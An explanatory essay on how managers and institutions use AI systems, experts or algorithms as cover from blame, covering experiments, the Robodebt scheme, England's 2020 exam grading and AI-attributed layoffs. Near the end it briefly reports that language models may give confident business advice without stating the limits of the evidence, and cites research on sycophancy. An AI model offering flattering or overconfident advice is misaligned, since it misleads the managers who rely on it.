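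The researchers deliberately made the recommendation a poor one by using a forecasting formula that does not suit a growing series, when sales were growing by about 5% a year. The instructions warned that the board would question the competence of anyone who missed actual sales by more than 10% and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers would not have to justify anything if they left the recommendation unchanged, however wrong it proved.

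| Adviser | Excuse available | Average adjustment to the advice | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI system | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI system | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

With the human expert, the excuse cut the average adjustment almost in half (p = 0.008). Forecast error rose as a result, though the increase was only weakly significant. Managers in general knew that larger adjustments would make their forecasts more accurate, so the smaller adjustments are good evidence of defensive decisions. The auditors who deferred to an unrealistic decision aid when they feared a lawsuit behaved similarly.

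Managers who had the excuse felt less responsible for the forecast whether the adviser was human or AI, but on average they followed the advice more closely only when it came from a human. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that a superior would accept blaming an AI system. Managers who felt comfortable dealing with such systems were an exception. When they had the excuse, they adjusted the AI's advice by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% among those who felt uncomfortable. The researchers treat this comfort as a sign that managers saw the AI as socially competent. However, they measured comfort after the decision, with questions from a survey about robots, and only 33 managers had both an AI adviser and an excuse.

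The difference between the human and the AI adviser is also uncertain (p = 0.059). The researchers dropped 82 of the original 225 participants for failing comprehension questions, which left 87 managers without an excuse and 56 with one. If the instructions about the excuse confused more people, the managers who remained in the groups with an excuse may have been unusually attentive.

The stakes were also small. Under the experiment's pay scheme, the extra error with the human expert cost a manager at most about five cents, so a slight reluctance to write a paragraph could have outweighed it. The researchers reply that laziness would have made managers use the excuse equally often with both advisers. That is a fair point, but it depends on the same uncertain difference in how often managers used the excuse with each adviser.

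Software may also serve this purpose. Aschauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Stout and others (2014) in which people who expected to have to justify their decisions preferred to let an automated program make travel arrangements rather than make them themselves.

### Handing over a choice between charities

In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI system than to a human. Each participant considered donating either $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria or $7 to give seven children vitamin A. In the versions with real consequences, the researchers paid out about one donation in ten. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI system, and others to a randomly drawn participant. Those who delegated would never learn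 which charity got the money.

In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, which drew on broader samples of Germans and Americans, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the other person.

Participants in the first experiment explained their decisions in their own words. Nearly the same number of people said they wanted to hand over responsibility whether they delegated to a human (12 of 27, or 44%) or to the AI (13 of 68, or 19%). The percentage is lower for the AI because many more people delegated to it, so it isn't clear evidence that responsibility matters less with AI. The two groups differed more on accuracy, as 30 people delegated to the AI because they thought it would make a better decision, while only one person gave that reason for delegating to a human. By their own account,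 the additional people who delegated to the AI mostly wanted a more accurate decision.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief was partly an excuse. Nobody had told the participants how the AI worked or how good it was. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated ordinary people. To test their suspicion, the researchers varied whether the donation was real or imaginary in the second experiment. When it was real, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a human fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real, at 2.81 on a five-point scale compared with 2.63. The ratings did not change among people who could delegate only to a human.

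The researchers conclude that people convince themselves to trust the AI because they want to avoid making the choice themselves. The results are consistent with this, but the change in ratings is small, and people may have thought harder about the AI when money was involved. If the researchers are right, asking managers whether they delegate for accuracy or for protection won't reliably show why they delegate, because a manager who wants protection may sincerely believe that the AI is accurate.

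This experiment concerns relief from a hard choice that one would have to live with. It is not strictly about cover, because participants did not have to explain themselves to anyone. Of the people who found the decision very difficult, 41% delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. A manager who struggles with a decision may want the same relief even if her superiors would never question her.

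### Distrust and a sense of duty

If people hand over decisions to escape guilt or blame, they should be keener to delegate dismissals than promotions. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this with 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany. Participants imagined being the chief information officer of a large company and predicted how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Some read that the company would promote the engineers with the highest scores, and others that it would dismiss those with the lowest. Participants could make the predictions themselves or use an algorithm's. Nearly half first did ten practice rounds that showed how far the algorithm's predictions were from each engineer's real score.

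Only 23% used the algorithm: 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be chance. The practice rounds had a much larger effect, cutting the share who used it from 30% to 15%. People who had more confidence in the algorithm's forecasts were also much more likely to use it. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms outweighed the wish to avoid blame.

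The evidence for distrust is better than the evidence against blame avoidance. The odds of delegating a dismissal could have been anywhere from about 30% lower than the odds of delegating a promotion to more than twice as high, so the experiment was too small to rule out a sizable effect. The participants also had no superior, and imaginary dismissals cause little guilt. Declining the algorithm was not necessarily a mistake. It was off by 20.0 points on a 100-point scale and the participants by 20.7, so they had little reason to give up a task they might have enjoyed. The data are from 2018, and people who now use chatbots every day may react differently to watching a machine make errors.

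Hüholt and Szech describe a later study by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) that had a contrasting result. Faced with a fictional layoff decision, people who decided on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate to AI than those who acted for someone else. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was relief from responsibility. But company managers usually act for someone else, the role in which people were less inclined to delegate.

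Managers may also feel that an algorithm leaves the responsibility with them. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers decided whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. The managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm had recommended using the data than when the human resources department had. In morally neutral cases, the source of the advice made no difference. The university explains that managers can tell themselves that recruitment specialists know better, but cannot share guilt with a program. Managers may therefore think harder before agreeing to an algorithm's recommendation.

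This matches the forecasting experiment, in which managers used a human expert, but not an AI system, as an excuse. It also matches the studies of bank employees, in which observers held a person more responsible for an error when her teammate was an AI system rather than a human. Managers seem to be realistic about how much blame they would face.

The Karlsruhe results differ from those of the other two experiments, perhaps because the human alternative to the AI was different. In Karlsruhe it was a random stranger, and it is hard to justify letting a stranger decide. In the other two experiments it was a specialist whose advice a superior would probably respect. A manager who wants a defensible decision may therefore prefer a respected expert and turn to AI when no expert is available, or when an expert would take weeks and cost a great deal. The experiments do not test this directly, because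 none of them offered a manager both at once.

### What it costs to be seen using AI

Asking an expert for advice seldom harms a manager's reputation, but using AI can. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll reported four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People expected colleagues and managers to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI at work, and were less willing to tell them about it. Their fear was justified, because other participants rated employees described as getting help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got help from other sources or no help at all. In a simulated hiring task, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to choose candidates who used it regularly, while frequent users preferred such candidates. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for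 the task.

In the model of the manager, this penalty means she gets less credit when the aid succeeds and perhaps more blame when it fails, and both make her slower to delegate. The hiring result suggests that the penalty depends on whether her boss uses AI, so it may fade as more senior people do.

Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows that such worries can make people's work worse. He hired 450 American remote workers to categorize images using AI recommendations, and an evaluator's feedback would influence whether they got a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how often a worker had relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less and became less accurate, even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. The effect persisted when the evaluator was told about their strong record. The workers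 feared that relying heavily on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment.

These were defensive decisions too, since the workers gave up accuracy to look better to the person judging them, but they protected themselves by overriding the AI. The contrast with the auditors and the forecasters suggests that whether people follow or override the AI depends on which choice their audience would question. A court may ask an auditor why she ignored a tool her profession trusts, while an evaluator may wonder what a worker contributes if she accepts every recommendation.

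People also change their behavior when a machine can correct them in public. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin, 2024) compares tennis umpires' calls before and after top tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overrule a call when a player challenges it. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall after the change. But they also called more balls in, so they wrongly called fewer good balls out and more out balls in. A wrong call of "out" stops the rally, which may make a reversal more embarrassing. The researchers attribute the shift to the psychological discomfort of being overruled. Umpires cannot delegate the call, so the study provides little evidence about adoption. It does suggest that a visible machine check can make people more careful while also pushing them toward the less embarrassing error.

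In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) told some participants in an online work task that an AI system would evaluate them and others that humans would. Those told to expect an AI evaluator produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, though this did not seem to explain the difference in quality. People who expect an AI system to review their decisions may therefore put less care into them, which matters for companies that plan to use AI as a check on managers.

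### An AI system on the org chart

Companies can also change how much responsibility managers feel by changing what they call the software. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organization listed AI agents (software that can act independently) on its organizational or workflow charts. One logistics executive described an AI agent that had a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else". The practice was most common in large firms and in technology and financial services.

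The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with usable responses from 813 managers. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Within each field, the groups saw the same documents with different introductions. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organizational chart. A third read that the author was Alex, a human employee.

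The label had no significant effect on any main outcome across the whole sample. Effects appeared among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational charts. The table shows averages for these managers in the AI tool group and the estimated change when the author was ALEX-3.

| Outcome | AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
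| Share who asked for a further review at a possible cost to themselves | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's corrections that were right, fell by about 16%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a popular summary from the consulting firm that employs three of the paper's authors, reports an 18% fall in errors identified but leaves out that the effects were limited to about a quarter of managers.

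Wiles and colleagues attribute the result to how people think about tools and staff. A manager treats a spreadsheet's mistakes as her own, but the mistakes of an employee she supervises seem to belong to the employee. One manager told them that an AI's mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Yet the company can't discipline ALEX-3, and a superior, customer or court will still look for a person to hold responsible. The managers may be counting on protection from blame that they won't get. The researchers call this difference between perceived and enforceable responsibility an accountability wedge.

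Trust is another possible explanation. In an interview for HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that managers tend to assume their organization would not assign them a bad AI employee. But if managers had trusted ALEX-3, they should have asked for fewer further reviews, and they asked for more. Wiles thinks they were passing on a job they no longer regarded as theirs.

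Part of the increase may have been sensible. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review when they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalized them for requesting one when they had caught most, so managers who had checked less carefully had better reason to ask. In the control group, 98% requested a review when it was free, but only 45% did when it could cost them money.

The subgroup result is less certain than its size suggests. If the share in the experiment was the same as in the survey, the subgroup contained about 190 managers divided among three labels, and subgroup findings often fail to hold up when the average effect is zero. The researchers did have a reason to expect this result, since a label should matter more where it matches something real in the organization. They also did not find the same pattern for managers' own use of AI, industry or firm size.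 But firms chose for themselves whether to list AI agents, so although the experiment shows how their managers respond to a label, it cannot show that the org chart caused that response.

The label changed how managers checked the work, but had little effect on how much authority they wanted to give AI. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more likely to recommend letting AI systems decide without human approval, or to prefer spending on AI to hiring staff. Feeling less responsible can therefore lead to delegation that nobody has approved, because the manager still signs the document but reviews it less carefully.

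### Blame, speed and workload

Avoiding blame is only one of several reasons to use AI, and usually not the one people mention. In the AI tool group of the org-chart experiment, about 90% of managers whose firms did not list AI agents said they were excited by AI's potential to make them more productive, and similar shares wanted to adopt it and learn to use it. The survey asked little about which decisions managers hand over, and managers might not admit to protecting themselves anyway. Still, the simplest explanation for most everyday use of AI is that it saves time.

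Saving time can also justify using a less accurate aid. Suppose a manager needs half an hour per decision and is right 90% of the time, while an AI system needs three minutes of her time and is right 85% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the system saves her 45 hours and makes five more errors. If her time is worth €60 an hour, the saving is €2,700, so delegating serves the organization's interest as long as an error costs it less than €540. If an error costs €5,000, the organization loses a net €22,300, and she must have another reason for delegating. She might fear blame, or she might want to go home on time, since she saves the hours while the organization pays for the errors.

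Field data seldom separate these motives, because a tool that makes a decision easier to defend usually makes it quicker too. The administrators in Mason City, for example, were short of time as well as anxious to protect their teachers. Experiments can separate the motives better by keeping time and effort constant. In the org-chart experiment, every manager had the same documents and the same 20 minutes, so saving time cannot explain why the label mattered. In Karlsruhe, delegating to a person saved as much effort as delegating to the AI, so convenience cannot explain why people preferred the AI, though it may well explain why some delegated at all. Almog's image workers had the same AI recommendations whether or not the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, which isolates the effect of being watched. However, none of the three experiments measured fear of blame for a decision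 that turned out badly.

The forecasting experiment comes closest to that, since the managers' advice and pay were the same with and without the excuse. Even there, the punishment was a writing task, so avoiding blame also meant avoiding work. Real organizations combine the two as well. Aschauer and colleagues cite Fildes and Goodwin (2007), who found that forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments when they had to explain each one in writing. A company that introduces such a rule to discourage careless overrides makes disagreeing with the software more work and also creates a record of who disagreed. An experimenter could separate these effects by requiring a note of the same length from all managers, whether they follow or override the advice, and varying only whether a superior will read it.

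## What happened when institutions blamed a system

An institution that relied on a faulty system may have to explain itself for years, whereas blame in an experiment lasts a few minutes. Some institutions are arranged so that nobody has to explain what went wrong. The economist Davies calls this an accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine*. An organization hands its decisions to a complicated rule book or standard procedure, and when something goes wrong, nobody can find the source of the mistake. Davies adds that the arrangement must also keep the complaints of the people it affects from changing how the system works, a condition quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reader's note on the book.

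The note gives the example of a hotel company executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives and the room is not ready. The clerk at the desk can offer a voucher but not a room, and has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done, so the complaint never reaches anyone who could hire more cleaners.

An accountability sink can exist without a computer. *Accountability sinks*, a blog post by 250bpm, retells how 440 ground squirrels landed at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in April 1999 without import papers. They could not go on to the customer in Athens, and nobody was able to correct the error or send them back. Airport staff followed an order to destroy them and threw them into an industrial shredder.

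Cover and accountability sinks often occur together, but cover protects the person who made a decision, while an accountability sink keeps complaints from reaching anyone who could change that decision. Mason City's administrators wanted cover for their teachers, but complaints about *Friday Night Lights* still reached an official who could put the book back.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability": people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This is a reasonable guide to who should answer for a decision, but often someone else does, as when angry guests shout at the clerk. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that employees who use decision software usually had no say in adopting it, yet in many workplaces they keep final responsibility for the results. Changing a decision should also include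 controlling the system that makes it. A minister cannot review hundreds of thousands of benefit files, but can approve or stop the system that does.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. It is unusually well documented because of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Most of the detail below comes from her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

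Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared the earnings recipients declared with the annual figures employers gave the tax office. When the two differed, staff looked at the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide pay details.

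Robodebt set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, more than 14 times as many as staff would have reviewed at the old rate. Recipients had to go online and explain the difference between the income they had reported and their employer's figure themselves. If they did not respond, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and treated each fortnight's average as the person's actual income.

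Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and drew benefits for the second half. The system takes her annual income of A$26,000 from tax office records and averages it to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no earnings. She owes nothing, but she is billed for A$5,850 plus a 10% penalty, a total of A$6,435.

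To avoid the debt, she would have had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people reply online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

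Officials in the Department of Human Services devised the scheme, and the government expected it to provide most of a A$1.7 billion saving over five years. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. On 20 February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing paper that recorded the department's view that the law would have to change, and he agreed that officials should work on this. Eleven days later, the proposal drafted for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

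### Who gave Robodebt its cover

By the end of 2016 the press was reporting many stories about people who had received bills for money they did not owe. Ministers defended the computer, insisted that nothing had changed, attacked the people who complained, and said they were recovering taxpayers' money. For a time, the blame fell on the recipients rather than the computer, which is not what one would expect if the computer's purpose had been to take the blame.

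Lawyers and a watchdog provided most of the departments' protection. Holmes wrote that in early 2017 the Department of Social Services "obtained cover" from one of its own lawyers, who advised that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort". The advice cited no statute or court decision. Officials gave it to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, but at first left out the contrary advice from 2014. When he pressed them, they produced it with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's debts were accurate given the information available, and that its rules reflected the law. Staff of the Department of Human Services had contributed a good deal to his report. Ministers and officials then cited the report against journalists, welfare groups, academics and a critical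 Senate committee.

Process accountability failed badly here. The scheme had a legal opinion and an independent review, but the opinion was weak and the reviewer relied on what the departments told him. Later, in August 2018, a private law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the advice finalized nor acted on it. The government also hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to fix some of the scheme's problems, but never took delivery of a critical report the firm had prepared.

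Recipients could win an appeal without changing how the scheme operated, which meets Davies's condition. Several members of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services recalculated those recipients' debts but went on averaging everyone else's income. It should have either appealed against the rulings or stopped averaging. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument had worked.

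The scheme ended only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt using other evidence, hoping that a result of zero would end the case. The second was settled, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, almost three years after the first wave of press reports, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

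### Who paid for Robodebt

Welfare recipients were harmed first. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told reporters that the government's welfare agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017 (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). Others spent months proving that they owed nothing, and press reports at the time linked the scheme to a young man's suicide.

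Taxpayers then covered the compensation. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in other debts. A class action led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes a further settlement of A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. The government is also paying A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the settlement. Lawyers expect to begin the individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than a decade after the first wrong bills.

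The people who ran the scheme faced much lighter consequences. A public service inquiry into 16 people found that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations. Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. The government could not punish either of them because both had left the public service, though they have to disclose the findings if they apply for government work. Four officials who had stayed received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands, SBS News (2024) reported.

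The inquiry almost didn't cover the two former agency heads. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, some of those affected argued that nobody had the power to investigate former heads, and Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to settle the question. By then, Campbell had led two other departments, including foreign affairs, and held a defense post. She resigned from that post after the royal commission's report and later said she was a scapegoat, according to Information Age, a technology news site.

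Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because some of the most important admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

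Morrison, who became prime minister in 2018, was one of the other four. The anti-corruption commission concluded that he had not acted corruptly and attributed his failure to realize that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as clearing him of the royal commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet. The anti-corruption commission considered a narrower question than whether he had made a good decision. Still, the defense that served him best was that his officials had misinformed him, which did not require mentioning a computer. The managers in the forecasting experiment likewise treated a human expert as a better excuse than an AI system.

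Holmes thought the automation was partly to blame. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail bias", the limited damage that one prejudiced official can do, from "wholesale bias", which a system applies to everyone it processes. Robodebt's error was wholesale because the mistake was in the rule. But officials chose the rule, and some knew of the legal objection before the system existed.

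Davies says accountability sinks make the source of mistakes impossible to identify. In this case it was possible, but it took a royal commission with 303 hours of hearings, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents. Even then, accounts of who was responsible differed. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* attributes the scheme to a "relatively small number" of public servants who made poor decisions, whereas Holmes also criticized ministers, the Ombudsman and other watchdogs, and said that politicians set the culture of the public service.

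Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations would make it harder for a similar scheme to continue despite complaints. The commission recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear way to challenge it, and that agencies publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions in welfare cases, and that departments record their reasons whenever they leave legal advice in draft. These measures could have exposed Robodebt's error sooner, though they would not have corrected its calculations.

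### England's exam grades

The algorithm that graded England's school-leavers in 2020 failed much faster. After the government canceled exams because of the pandemic, Ofqual, the exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardize teachers' predicted grades. It relied heavily on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. In simplified form, if teachers expected four A grades in a class of ten, but the school's record suggested two, the two highest-ranked pupils kept their A grades and the next two got something lower. Those two could not improve their grades by showing that their work deserved an A, because the algorithm did not use pupils' work.

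The algorithm lowered more than a quarter of a million A-level results, according to Times Higher Education's *Top DfE civil servant to step down after English exams fiasco* (2020). A-level results largely determine which university a student attends, and HuffPost UK's *PM Sacks Top Education Official After Exams Fiasco* reported that many students lost their places because of the lower grades. After a public outcry, the government abandoned the algorithm and accepted the teachers' grades for both A-levels and GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16.

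Prime Minister Boris Johnson had called the algorithm's grades "robust" and "dependable". *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’* (ITV News, 2020) reported that on 26 August 2020 he told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm". The word "mutant" suggests that the algorithm had changed into something its makers did not intend, but standardization was meant to lower grades that looked too generous. The algorithm made many unfair decisions about individual pupils because it was designed to make the overall results look plausible.

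Ministers did not agree on whom to blame. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, blamed Ofqual, according to City A.M.'s *Top Department for Education civil servant to leave position*. Ofqual's head, Sally Collier, had stepped down on 25 August. Williamson kept his job, but on the day of Johnson's remark the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, would also leave, because the prime minister wanted "fresh official leadership".

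Kevin Courtney, a teachers' union leader, called Johnson's comments "brazen" and accused him of shrugging off a disaster his own government had created, according to PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020). *Gavin Williamson should go too*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank, made a more careful version of the argument. It disclosed that Slater sat on the institute's board. It accepted that the officials might reasonably have left if they gave bad advice, but said nobody outside yet knew what they had advised or what Williamson had asked them. It also wanted Parliament to examine earlier decisions, including closing schools, cancelling exams, and the weight that Ofqual's official duties gave to protecting the integrity of results.

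Johnson's phrase may have made the government seem less to blame to some listeners, though the news reports don't show whether it did. It did not protect Slater, who lost his post the same day, and the officials closest to the algorithm resigned.

### AI as the announced cause of layoffs

In those cases an automated system helped make the decision. A company can also make a decision for other reasons and name AI as the cause afterward, which journalists call AI washing. This explanation can work even if the AI was not in use.

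In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer at a summit in India that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". According to Rogelberg (2026), *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, Altman also said that he did not know the exact percentage, that AI was displacing some workers, and that he expected the effect to become noticeable in the next few years. Because Altman sells AI, his admission that some companies exaggerate its effects may be more credible than a critic's claim, but it is still only an impression.

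The forecasting firm Oxford Economics had suggested a motive the month before. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm's analysts suspected some companies of presenting layoffs as good news, because investors prefer to hear about new technology than about weak demand or past over-hiring. In the model of the manager, an executive who says that AI can do the work may get credit for foresight instead of the blame that comes with admitting to having hired too many people.

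Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts job-cut announcements, recorded nearly 55,000 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all the cuts it recorded. Employers attributed more than four times as many, 245,000, to market and economic conditions. More companies would probably have cited AI if it were an irresistible explanation. But the figures are based on the reasons employers gave, so they cannot show how many of the 55,000 cuts were actually due to AI.

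Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and in general it was not. This is a fair argument against mass replacement, but it is not evidence that any particular company lied about why it cut jobs. Even if all 55,000 people lost their jobs to AI and the software did all of their work, output per worker in a country with roughly 160 million workers would rise by about 0.03%, far too little to notice in national statistics.

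The other evidence is similarly hard to apply to a particular layoff. Rogelberg cites a survey of thousands of senior executives in four countries, in which nearly 90% said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years, and the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change in the mix of occupations or the length of unemployment through March 2026. However, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson had reported a 13% relative decline in employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment among most experienced workers stayed the same or grew. AI could therefore be a real cause of layoffs in some occupations and an excuse in others.

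Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, suggests a simpler check, which is to read past the headline. In Lichtenberg's article, he says that companies announcing AI layoffs often say only that they expect AI to cover the work. They may sincerely believe this and be wrong. In April 2026, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, cited AI when it announced layoffs of about 1,000 people, or 16% of its staff. To judge that explanation, an outsider would need to know whether AI was already doing their work, whether Snap had planned the cuts before it bought the software, and whether it later hired people to do the same jobs. Companies seldom publish any of this.

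The reason a company gives for a decision can be part excuse and part cause. Suppose a company hired 300 people too many during a boom, and AI can now do the work of another 100. It lays off all 400 and says that AI has changed what it needs. That is true for a quarter of the jobs, but no employee can tell which group they were in. The same problem came up with the Belgian companies that hired consultants, because their tax records could not show whether managers had already wanted the cuts. A company may also lay people off to pay for AI, which would make AI a cause of the cuts even though it did none of the employees' work.

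Anyone who loses a job this way faces something like an accountability sink. If an executive says the company over-hired, employees can dispute it and shareholders can ask who approved the hiring. A claim about where technology is going is harder to dispute. But the executive made the decision and could reverse it, so under Davies's law the executive remains accountable for it.

### Where the blame went

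In Australia and England, blame shifted between people more than it shifted to a machine. The officials and ministers responsible for Robodebt avoided most of the blame for almost three years by relying on a legal opinion and the Ombudsman's report. In England, the prime minister and the education secretary were blaming an algorithm and a regulator within weeks, but two senior officials still lost their jobs. In both countries, people could deflect blame by pointing to the machine only while others believed it worked. Once it had plainly failed, people asked who had chosen it and who had known.

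The difference in timing probably owes much to how the complaints arrived. Pupils in England got their grades on the same day, so parents, teachers and journalists could compare cases immediately, and universities were waiting for an answer. People targeted by Robodebt got separate letters, often had little money or confidence, and each had to show that the figures were wrong. Some had moved and never saw a letter. A faulty system can protect an institution for longer when the people it harms cannot easily find each other.

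Leaders generally faced lighter consequences than the officials under them, although most of the officials affected were not junior. Collier, for example, ran a regulator and Slater ran a department. In Australia, the officials who had stayed in the public service were penalised, while the two former department heads faced findings without sanctions. SBS News reported that the public service inquiry also found that some senior staff had given junior staff unmanageable amounts of work and then deflected accountability. Adensamer and colleagues discuss the related problem of many hands, in which a group is clearly responsible but nobody can say how much each member is to blame. This makes it easy for each of the 12 people who shared the 97 breaches to blame the others.

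These cases cannot show how often blaming a system works, because they are the ones in which it failed. A system that gave good advice as well as protection from blame would have caused no scandal, and neither would a bad system whose victims gave up. In the first Robodebt court case, the department tried to recalculate the debt to zero so that the case would end before a judge could rule on averaging. If that had worked and nobody else had sued, the letters might have kept going out, and the Ombudsman's favorable report might still be the best-known account of the scheme.

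## What an AI system needs in order to be a defensible adviser

To give a manager as much protection as the legal opinion and the Ombudsman's report gave Robodebt's officials, an AI system must answer her question, give reasons that her superiors will accept, give much the same answer if someone asks again, leave a record, avoid errors that make her look foolish, and have the backing of people her superiors respect. A system could do all of this and still give bad advice.

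### An answer to every question

A credit score predicts only missed payments, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will respond to questions about a merger, a dismissal or a school library. Current systems therefore easily meet the requirement to answer a wide range of questions, but the quality of their answers is much less even. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested AI systems on legal research and counted an answer as correct only if it met every grading criterion. On average, the systems correctly answered 44% of questions about health law and 15% of those about family law. Even the best model reached only 24% in the hardest area. A manager who asks about both subjects will get fluent answers to both and can't tell from the writing which is more likely to be wrong.

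Managers also ask vague questions. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models 30 business problems, ranging from strategy to daily operations. The advice improved at every level once people had cleared up the ambiguities, mostly because it followed the constraints in each problem more closely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) raises the concern that models offer practical advice without stating the limits of the evidence for it. For example, if a chain's larger stores have more staff and sell more per customer, a model may recommend hiring, although the figures do not show that extra staff would raise sales.

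A system that answered "don't know" in uncertain cases would make fewer mistakes, but it would give a manager no protection from blame in the cases where she most wants it.

### Reasons a superior will accept

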